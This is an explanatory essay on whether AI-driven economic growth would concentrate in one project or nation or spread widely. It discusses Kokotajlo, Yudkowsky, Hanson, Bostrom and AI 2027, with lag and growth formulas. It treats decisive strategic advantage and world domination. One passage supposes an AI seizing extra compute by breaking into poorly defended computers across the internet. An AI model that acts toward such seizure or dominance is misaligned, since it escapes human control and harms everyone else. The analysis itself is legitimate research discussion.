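# How Economic Growth Would Be Distributed Under Fast and Distributed AI Takeoffs

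## What it means for growth to be concentrated or shared

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the economy or far surpassing humans. Many people who study takeoffs expect economic growth to speed up during one, and some expect it to speed up enormously. They disagree about whether nearly all of that growth would go to one company or country or be spread across many.

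Barnett (2020) described the disagreement in terms of inequality in *Preface to the sequence on economic growth*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Barnett defined a local takeoff (also called "foom") as one in which economic growth is distributed extremely unevenly after the creation of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A global or multipolar takeoff, which can also be called distributed, is any takeoff that is not local, with growth spread more evenly "across projects, nations, or people". Barnett drew a parallel with the Industrial Revolution, after which some nations grew rich and others did not. The post introduced a planned series on growth theory and left open which kind of takeoff was more likely.

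These definitions are loose, since anything short of extreme unevenness counts as multipolar. If two American companies split all the growth, the takeoff is arguably multipolar across projects but as local as possible across nations.

### The vocabulary of growth

Growth usually means growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. GDP includes only final goods and services to avoid double counting. When a smelter sells metal to a phone maker, for example, the metal enters GDP only through the price of the phone. *The Solow-Swan model of economic growth*, a later post in Barnett's series, explains that economists can also calculate GDP by adding up incomes, because whatever a buyer spends, a seller receives.

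GDP per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. Growth by a constant percentage each year is exponential, and at 2% a quantity doubles about every 35 years. Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example. If American GDP is eight times British GDP today and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

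Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself keeps rising. Some expect AI to cause this because an economy could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce more output to build still more. Forethought finds this argument good but admits that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate greatly. If the argument holds, and a country's growth rate rises with the size of its economy, the larger of two self-contained economies grows faster and the gap between them widens without anyone trying to widen it.

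Hyperbolic growth is the best-known superexponential kind. Suppose an economy takes 16 years to double, then 8, then 4, then 2, each doubling taking half as long as the last. All the doublings, infinitely many of them, fit into 32 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

where $A$ is the growing quantity and $k$ a constant. With $r = 1$ growth is exponential. With any $r$ above 1 it is hyperbolic, and $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date (the halving example has $r = 2$). It is tempting to treat "superexponential" and "hyperbolic" as the same thing, and Ord shows that they differ. Under $dA/dt = A \log A$ the growth rate climbs without limit, so $A$ outruns every exponential, yet $A$ is still finite at every date.

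Researchers can use a hyperbolic curve to model growth without believing that output will become infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Researchers claim instead that the curve may fit for a while, which could be long enough for AI to improve by many orders of magnitude.

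Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps design a better one, which then helps design a better one still, might produce such a curve in AI itself. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans do almost all of the work and cases where AI does all of it. Developers already use AI to write code for new AI systems and to run experiments on them. Faster self-improvement also affects how growth is distributed, because it widens the gap in capability between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

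Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others through trade, copying, publication or theft, tends to make growth more shared. Copying is generally easier than discovering. Forethought gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose makers copied and improved on training techniques from American companies.

Diffusion can be quick because many people can use an idea at once, which is not true of a machine. Five workers with one shovel have to take turns, but every crew in the world can use a better way of digging at the same time. Economists call ideas "nonrival" because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. *The Solow-Swan model of economic growth* illustrates the difference with two islands. Copying all the workers and tools of one island onto an empty island next door roughly doubles total output. If the workers also do research and pool what they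 find, output may more than double, since twice as many researchers are adding to knowledge that both islands use.

AI is partly nonrival and partly rival. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. Running the copies takes chips and electricity, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. So a competitor who steals the leader's model does not get the leader's chips. An owner can also keep the file secret, so a nonrival model is not necessarily available to everyone.

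### Speed and distribution are separate axes

The foom scenario is both fast and local, which makes it easy to treat the two properties as one. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett (2020) lists whether a takeoff is local or global and how long it lasts as separate dimensions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, compares two well-known definitions of takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if AI goes from human-level to superintelligent in minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even that would be extremely rapid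 by historical standards. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, another LessWrong post, argues that people often say "slow" when they mean "smooth". A smooth takeoff might well take fewer years than a jumpy one, because AI would be helping to build AI throughout and not just near the end. The terms "fast" and "slow" are clearest when they refer only to calendar time.

With that settled, all four combinations of speed and distribution are possible.

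In a fast and concentrated takeoff, one company might automate AI research before its competitors and, for some months, control nearly all of the world's best cognitive labour. It could use that labour to design machines that build more machines. Forethought calculates that a company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubles it every month for nine months would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. In the same essay, Forethought describes this outcome as unlikely but "strikingly plausible".

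Growth could be just as fast with nobody far ahead. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. If it keeps falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If several suppliers sold interchangeable systems at those prices, AI labour would become a commodity like electricity, and a factory or clinic anywhere could buy as much of it as its other resources allowed it to use. The economist Robin Hanson disputed Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of a single runaway project but still thought that machine intelligence could make world output double within months.

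Britain's Industrial Revolution is a rough precedent for slow, concentrated growth. Britain's share of world GDP rose about eightfold, by Forethought's figure, and the rise took generations. Most of the world's output still came from elsewhere, so the concentration was moderate, but it did not depend on a lead of a few months. A country with a lasting advantage in chips and power stations could also pull ahead gradually.

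In the remaining case, growth is slow and shared. AI may turn out to be what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology", which Genewein and colleagues take to mean that its effects are no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and arrive at a pace to which societies can adjust. Hospitals and firms in many countries would buy much the same systems and spend decades reorganising their work around them, as factories once did with electric motors. Slow growth can still be concentrated if rich firms adopt first and keep their lead. It is shared only if later adopters take up the technology before the early ones get very far ahead.

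### Projects, nations and people

A claim that growth is uneven needs to specify what is growing and across which units. The units can be projects (the companies, laboratories or government programmes that develop AI), nations or people. The growth can be in AI capability (what the systems can do), output (the goods and services an economy produces) or income (what someone is paid).

AI capability can advance for years without a matching rise in economic output. Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves rapidly inside laboratories while the wider economy adopts it slowly. Outsiders would see little until the laboratories decided to deploy what they had. A project could therefore be far ahead of the world in capability and barely affect GDP, which is one reason people disagree about whether GDP is a good test of takeoff. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the American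 security think tank CNAS, applies similar reasoning to states. It concludes that neither the United States nor China would become dominant simply by having artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level over a wide variety of tasks. The state would also have to use AGI for valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which might sometimes be unworkable.

Output can also grow in one country while much of the income from it goes to another. In an example from Forethought, American companies have the best AI and sell its services to manufacturers in Germany. German workers follow the AI's instructions to build robots with German machines. Production takes place in Germany in either case, but a single American supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, whereas competition between several suppliers might leave most of them with the German firms.

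GDP figures would show part of this, since Germany's payments for imported AI services are subtracted from German GDP and count towards American GDP. They would not show it if the American company bought the factories, because what the robots made would count as German output even though the profits went to shareholders outside Germany.

Suppose the company does this in every country, and output everywhere grows by the same factor. Output growth is then perfectly even across nations, but income growth is about as uneven across people as it could be, because most of it goes to whoever owns shares in the company. Conversely, ten evenly matched laboratories in one country, all barred from selling abroad, could produce a takeoff that is distributed across projects but local to one nation.

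### Measuring a lead

The most familiar measure is a country's share of world output. The United States has about 25%, and in the extreme case Forethought considers, the leading country ends up with more than 99%.

The level gap is the ratio of the leader's output or capability to the follower's at one moment, such as the factor of eight between the American and British economies. The leader can have a small level gap with either a small or a large share of the total. A leader twice the size of each of nine equal rivals has a level gap of 2 and about 18% of the total. If it has only one rival, half its size, the gap is the same but its share is two thirds.

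A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If British output doubles every 30 years, roughly the recent pace for countries in general, Britain needs three doublings, or 90 years, to reach today's American output, and American output will have grown by then.

The clock-time lead is usually the most practical measure of a gap in AI capability, because capability has no natural unit. Ord calls measuring intelligence "extremely thorny" and notes that recent models often track computational efficiency instead. The same tests can show that the follower's newest system scores what the leader's scored six months ago, whereas it is hard to say what it would mean for one system to be three times as intelligent as another.

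Shares and ratios are relative, so a country can fall behind on both while getting richer. If world output rises a hundredfold and a country's share drops from 4% to 1%, its output has still grown 25-fold.

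## How a lead in time becomes a gap in output

Suppose two economies follow exactly the same path, one of them $D$ years behind. The follower produces today what the leader produced $D$ years ago, so the leader is bigger by however much it has grown since then. If $Y_L$ and $Y_F$ are the two outputs and $g$ is the leader's growth rate,

$$\ln\frac{Y_L(t)}{Y_F(t)} = \int_{t-D}^{t} g(s)\,ds$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the level gap, and the right-hand side adds up the leader's growth rate over the last $D$ years. The rate $g$ is continuously compounded, so it is about 0.69 a year for an economy that doubles yearly. The table shows the level gap for three leads and three speeds of growth.

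| Leader's growth | One-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.002 | 1.015 | 1.03 |
| Doubling every year | 1.06 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Doubling every month | 2 | 64 | 4,096 |

For a given lead in time, faster growth means more inequality. If two economies both grow 3% a year, a one-year lead makes the leader 3% bigger than the follower. If both double every month, the same lead makes the leader 4,096 times as big. In both cases, the follower needs only a year to reach the leader's present level.

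An early version of this formula appears in Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), which starts from the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods sooner. In the paper's first model, the technology in use is the best that existed some years earlier, and education shortens the delay. A shorter delay is worth more when technology advances faster, and has no value if technology stands still.

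*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. At 2% annual growth, a 45-year lag means the leader's output is about 2.4 times the follower's. If output doubled every year, the same lag would make it about 35 trillion times the follower's, but either growth would stop or the lag would shrink long before the gap became that large.

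### A size advantage is also a lead in time

The argument from Forethought that one country could outgrow the rest begins with a country that is bigger, and says nothing about one that is earlier. Under hyperbolic growth these come to the same thing. Forethought uses the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is output at the start and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $k$ times output, so a country twice as big grows twice as fast.

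Suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's output, so that $kY_0$ is 0.02 for the leader and 0.01 for the follower. The leader then starts out growing at 2% a year and the follower at 1%. The leader's output is 6 times the follower's at year 40 and 51 times at year 49. By then the leader is growing at 100% a year and the follower is still growing at just under 2%.

On these curves, the leader's output would become infinite in year 50 and the follower's in year 100. The curves are identical apart from that 50-year shift, so the leader stays 50 years ahead while the gap in output grows. A smaller initial size advantage means a shorter lead. If the leader starts only 10% bigger, it is five years ahead, and the ratio of its output to the follower's rises slowly from 1.1 to 1.5 by year 40, then quickly to 6 by year 49.

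A lead in time can become a widening gap in output even if output stays finite at every date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of two groups whose economies both follow $e^{t^2}$, with one group one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the other's when the lagging group is at $t = 1$, and about 150 times as large when it is at $t = 2$.

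All these examples assume that each country grows by its own efforts alone. For most of history some societies were that isolated, and *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) found that the bigger ones advanced faster. In Kremer's model, more people means more inventors, and better technology feeds more people. The end of the last Ice Age, about 12,000 years ago, separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia. By 1500 the Old World, the largest, had the most advanced technology, according to a passage from Kremer in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*. The Americas came second, mainland Australia third, and the small island of Tasmania lacked some of mainland Australia's tools.

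But Kremer also points out that a larger population no longer gives a country this advantage once technology can spread between countries, even if it spreads after a very long delay. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer because it had the skills and institutions to use what people elsewhere had invented.

### When growth slows again

A gap in output levels can close as fast as it opened. Suppose the leader's output doubles every month for two years and then returns to growing 3% a year, and the follower takes the same path one year later. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's climbs to 4,096 and stays there until the leader slows down. The follower's output then keeps doubling every month for another year, so the ratio falls to about 65 after six months and 1.03 after a year.

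Accelerating growth has ended before. World population grew faster and faster for most of history, but by Kremer's figures its growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined. If an AI takeoff also levels off, a fixed lag produces extreme inequality only for a while. For the inequality to last, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage, for example to stop the follower by force or take the resources the follower would need.

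### Kokotajlo's argument for a dominant project

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead of a few months might be enough for that. "Decisive strategic advantage" is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's view that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

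Kokotajlo began with the best fleets of 1850, which iron-hulled steamships had made obsolete by 1860. He thought that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of change would take between 0.3 and 3 years.

The lag formula supports this conversion, since growing ten times as fast for a tenth of the time produces the same total growth. It also shows that the argument relies little on output, because an economy that grows at 2% for 30 years becomes only 1.8 times as large. Kokotajlo's conqueror wins with better weapons and could have an economy of ordinary size.

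Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project produces innovations at its own rate and chooses whether to publish or hoard each one. It can use its own hoard plus everything anyone has published. The project with the biggest hoard can therefore use more innovations than any rival, even if its rivals together innovate much faster, and its lead over the second-best project grows. If innovations also help produce more innovations, the lead grows faster still.

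Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep its technology to itself for about five years, living on money from investors, a parent company or a government. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo answered this counterexample by arguing that an entire economy leaks much more than one AI project.

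In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, and selling, leaks and spying cut this lead to six months. He likened those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But a speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make it 5 to 50 years, and much of that range is below the 30 years he was relying on.

### The mistake in the argument

A few months after writing the post, Kokotajlo found a bigger problem with its argument. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. He withdrew the argument in January 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

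Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 30 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 300 ideas a year, and 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. The leader would need 900 such ideas to stay three years ahead.

Whether the leader can get them depends on where its progress comes from. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the lead in ideas grows while the lead in clock time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. If they accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the first car is 9 metres ahead when the second sets off and 69 metres ahead ten seconds later, though its lead in time is still three seconds.

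Now suppose the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. This is like a strong wind supplying 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushing the second car just as hard. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

The level gap shrinks as well. A leader with 100 public ideas and 90 secret ones has 1.9 times as many ideas as a follower with only the public ones. If the public ideas increase to 10,000 and the secret ones to 900, the leader has only 1.09 times as many ideas as the follower, even though it has ten times as many secrets as before.

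So faster progress in general doesn't help the leader, because it shortens the leader's actual lead just as much as it shortens the lead needed for dominance. Kokotajlo concluded that a project responsible for a small fraction of the world's progress would struggle to stay 3 years ahead throughout a soft takeoff. Doing so would be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

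Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for dominance, if anyone could keep it. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. When a commenter asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas after all, he replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky".

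### Whether copying speeds up too

The clock-time lead shrinks only if followers obtain new ideas roughly as fast as researchers produce them. Another commenter on the 2021 review doubted that they would, because leaking and spying depend on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as AI research does. A leader could then build up many more secrets before any got out. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would be enough to offset the automatic shrinking.

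Under the lag formula, the gap in output widens if growth speeds up more than copying does. Suppose output doubles every 30 years and the follower is 30 years behind, so the leader produces twice as much. Then growth becomes 100 times as fast. If copying also becomes 100 times as fast, the lag drops to about four months and the leader still produces twice as much. If copying becomes only ten times as fast, the lag drops to three years. The leader's output doubles ten times in those three years, so the leader produces 1,024 times as much as the follower.

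Nelson and Phelps were dissatisfied with a fixed lag because people have more reason to adopt new techniques when the unused ones are more profitable. In their second model, the follower closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each year, so it gains more from copying the further behind it is. The gap, as a proportion of the follower's level, settles at the growth rate divided by that fraction.

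If the follower closes the difference in technology at a rate of 10% a year and the leader's technology improves by 3% a year, the leader ends up 1.3 times as advanced as the follower and almost nine years ahead. If technology doubles every year, the leader ends up about 8 times as advanced but only three years ahead. At that growth rate, a leader that stayed almost nine years ahead would be more than 400 times as advanced. If technology doubles every month, the leader ends up 84 times as advanced and about six months ahead. Faster growth still widens the technology gap in this model, but much less than it would if the lag stayed fixed.

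In 2025, in comments on the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo argued that human engineers would take about as long as they do now to take apart a foreign product and learn to make it. If the leader's technology was advancing at 100 times the normal speed, their copy would be obsolete before they finished it. Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay, replied that AI would speed up copying at least as much as invention, because someone copying a technology starts with clues that its inventor did not have.

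Kokotajlo turned out to be imagining a follower country with no superintelligent AI, while Davidson was imagining one whose AI was about as good as the leader's. Kokotajlo accepted that a country with its own superintelligent workforce might copy almost 100 times as fast.

Davidson considered how a follower with AI six months out of date would fare in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more or better chips. He estimated that six months could then amount to a millionfold difference in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or one doubling about every nine days. He found it plausible that the follower would copy too slowly to keep up, unless competing companies in the leading country sold it their own AI.

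He added that the follower would have AI roughly equal to the leader's once the software explosion ended, and could then catch up if the build-up of factories and robots would still take years. Kokotajlo expected that build-up to start earlier and go faster, so the leader would already have more than half of the world's productive economy by then. Neither had strong evidence about how fast factories and robots could multiply.

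The size of the gap therefore depends on the growth rate at the peak, how long the peak lasts, and how much of the lead in time remains when the peak begins. If output doubles monthly for only three months, a leader that is a year ahead never gets much more than eight times as big as the follower. Measuring how far apart AI developers are today is not enough to predict the gap, because their leads may change. If a one-year lead has shrunk to one month by the time output doubles monthly, the leader's output is only twice the follower's.

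## The case that one project would pull ahead of everyone

Anyone who expects a local takeoff has to explain why one project would still be well ahead of the rest when progress is fastest. The best-known explanation comes from Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. He used "local" to mean that a single AI system would produce most of the improvements to itself and keep them. He contrasted this with what he took to be Hanson's view, in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and the whole economy speeds up together.

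### Intelligence that improves itself

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to compound interest. A bondholder who spends the interest receives the same sum every year, but one who buys more bonds with it gets exponential growth. An AI that rewrites its own code is like the second bondholder, because improving itself makes it better at making further improvements. Technology was already improving roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same, so Yudkowsky expected faster than exponential progress once the researchers' own minds were improving too.

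He thought this loop would very probably either fizzle out or explode, because steady exponential growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He compared the AI to a pile of uranium, in which just adding more uranium can turn a chain reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

AI progress can compound without being sudden, so there are more possibilities between fizzling and exploding than this suggests. In Ord's growth equation, $dA/dt = kA^r$, an exponent of 0.5 gives growth that never stops, although its percentage rate keeps falling. An exponent of 1.1 gives hyperbolic growth, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the one before, so the AI would have to become about 1,000 times as capable before its doubling time halved.

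Besides compounding, Yudkowsky listed several things that could make progress jump, and argued that they didn't all have to happen. One was a sudden, large increase in computing power. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the improvements it has planned. It then gets many more processors by renting them or by breaking into poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the improvements would take five years.

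One difficulty, which Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that the first human-level AI might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply. A project that already has a tenth of the world's AI chips could end up with at most ten times as many, even if it took all the others.

Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is about the returns on reinvested cognition, meaning how much extra thinking power a system gets by using the thinking power it has to improve itself. It recounts a partly hypothetical argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked whether researchers who thought a million times as fast as humans would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. They would get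 through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and through all the years from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours.

Researchers who thought a million times faster would do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* notes that, in practice, inputs other than thought would limit the pace of progress. The thought experiment is a good argument that progress would speed up, but it doesn't show that only one project would have these researchers.

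### A small insight with large effects

Yudkowsky argued that one project might pull ahead of everyone else because a small insight could make an enormous difference. He expected the real intelligence explosion to start when an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do and could redesign itself from first principles.

His favourite precedent is the step from chimpanzees to humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees with little effect, then roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, who developed mathematics, guns and spaceships. He also cites the Wright brothers, who did not build a bigger version of an aeroplane that almost worked, and the atomic bomb, which had no slightly weaker forerunner.

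If AI has a threshold like this, a project only one month ahead could have a capability its rivals lack altogether. Without such a discontinuity, the second-best project would have a system almost as good, and the leader would have to rely on compounding or secrecy to pull ahead.

Christiano answered that evolution did not select for skill with technology, so chimpanzees could have been a few simple changes away from being much better at it. AI companies, by contrast, look hard for anything that makes their systems more useful, so they are unlikely to miss an easy tenfold improvement. Christiano also expected AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it.

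Yudkowsky granted that deliberately optimising for general ability should change the curve somewhat, but he saw no reason to expect a system with most of the ability and a tenth of the impact to come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* concludes that the chimpanzee analogy shouldn't carry much weight. That seems right, since we can infer little about thousands of funded engineers from one case of blind evolution, although the analogy does show that a jump is possible.

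### Why the gains would stay in one system

Even a large breakthrough gives a project little advantage if everyone else has it a week later. In 2008, Yudkowsky noted that AI programs almost never exchanged what they had learned. Their designs differed so much that programmers found it easier to give a new program raw data and let it learn from scratch. For the same reason, an AI could improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to an AI with different code. AIs sophisticated enough to trade such improvements would also be able to do AI theory, so he thought the intelligence explosion should already have begun by the time they existed.

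This barrier is much lower today. Leading companies build their language models in broadly similar ways, and DeepSeek's engineers could use techniques from American companies. A rival that obtains a whole model can run it. Gains now stay with one project mainly because its company keeps its methods and files secret, or because rivals lack the chips to use them.

Yudkowsky also argued that even if AIs shared their improvements, biological humans couldn't install them. He compared humans to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. Growth could then spread across many projects and still leave most people behind.

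### Hanson's objection about the number of innovations

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that makes tools, uses them to make better tools, and keeps nearly all of them to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real example he knew of was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he had lost most of his funding by the early 1970s.

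Hanson concluded from Engelbart's case that having most of the big ideas is not enough. Useful tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of people who build and use the tools. Engelbart couldn't manage without such a community, and it is unclear why a small AI project could.

Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A computer mouse helps a researcher a little but doesn't change the researcher's brain, while an AI that improves its own thinking applies the improvement to everything it does next, including small problems. He also doubted that a crowd is a good substitute for a better mind. He pointed out that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not the same as one scientist who has read everything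 the thousand have read.

Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams do. In his reply, Yudkowsky kept the number of innovations as large as Hanson said but changed who makes them. That works for insights an AI can reach by thinking and running experiments on its own computers. But some insights come only from use, such as when a hospital finds that a product fails in unexpected ways, and a closed project has no customers to report such failures.

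### Bostrom's race against the runner-up

Bostrom argued that one project could win without any secret ingredient if the last part of a takeoff was shorter than the project's lead over the runner-up. In his model, an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. At the "crossover", the AI starts contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else combined.

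Bostrom illustrates this with

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

where $I$ is the AI's intelligence, which also measures its own effort, and $c$ is the effort from people. The last $I$ comes from an assumption that the AI gets easier to improve as it gets smarter. If people alone could double its intelligence every 18 months, the first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and the AI is a thousand times as intelligent just under 18 months after the crossover.

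Suppose a rival follows the same curve six months behind. The leader is 2.3 times as intelligent as the rival a year after the crossover, 8 times after 17 months, and about 70 times three days before month 18, when Bostrom's equation gives infinite intelligence. But this widening depends on the assumption that improvement gets easier. If the difficulty stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, the equation gives ordinary exponential growth, and the ratio between a leader and a rival six months behind stays constant.

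To gauge how large a lead might realistically be, Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second country trailed the first by 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. Older secrets lasted longer; China, for example, kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years.

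Bostrom concluded that if a takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, two projects were very unlikely to go through it at the same time. If it lasted decades, several probably would. For lengths in between, either outcome was possible.

Even projects whose takeoffs overlap can end up far apart in capability. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The leader finishes in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. On this timetable, the leader finishes before the follower's crossover if its lead is longer than three months, as five of the six historical lags are.

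But those lags come from periods of ordinary progress, and a lead can shrink when everyone speeds up, as Kokotajlo realised after making his 2019 argument. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from outside the project. That suggests the rest of the world is improving similarly fast during those nine months. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, says that a promising project would attract more effort, but that it is a big leap to suppose the project could rival the whole world in producing what it needs.

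A long lead also doesn't guarantee dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for 49 months and did not take over the world. One participant in the reading group thought the United States could have by bombing Soviet cities. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

Bostrom gave two reasons an AI project might keep its lead better. Human employees can take bribes or move to a competitor, while an AI's parts have no separate interests and wouldn't leak secrets. Copying might also get harder as the gap grows. Bostrom compared the follower to a cyclist who is sheltered from the wind behind the leader but loses that shelter after falling too far back. Neither argument requires a sudden jump in ability.

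### A lead inside one company

The most detailed modern version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can do AI research. Its systems make its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and 3 times as fast by January 2027.

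In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. This is the scenario's closest answer to Hanson, because it gives the company a community of researchers in its own data centres. Yet this labour makes algorithmic progress only 4 times as fast as it would be without AI, because extra coders have diminishing returns and other parts of research limit the pace.

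At that speed, a six-month lead equals two years of progress by human researchers, and at ten times normal speed it would equal five years. This comparison covers only progress from better algorithms, not from additional chips. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress at the time, by the authors' estimate. Competitors can also use their own AI researchers, so they don't need five years to reach the leader's current level.

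OpenBrain protects its lead by keeping its best models in-house, so others can't use them to speed up their own research. The lead depends on this secrecy and doesn't require a missing insight or a sudden jump. The secrecy fails in February 2027, when Chinese spies, helped by an insider, steal Agent-2, the model before Agent-3, in under two hours. The theft narrows the gap, but China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power in the scenario and stays a few months behind.

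Co-author Eli Lifland explained the reasoning behind the takeoff forecast in episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026). The team first estimated how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. If humans would take three years and AI makes the work five times as fast, the step takes about seven months.

A newer version of the model separates coding from "research taste", the judgement needed to choose and interpret experiments. As Lifland recalled it, even unlimited coding labour speeds up progress only about 15-fold if research taste doesn't improve, so a faster explosion depends mostly on better taste. Each further tenfold gain in software efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by some factor. Progress accelerates if the previous tenfold gain multiplied research output by more than that factor. This condition expresses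 Yudkowsky's distinction between fizzling and exploding in quantities that researchers can try to estimate.

The authors now think a close race is more likely than a single clear leader. Lifland said that when they began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed it would stay ahead. OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using much more computing power before others did, and computing power has turned out to be less concentrated than they assumed.

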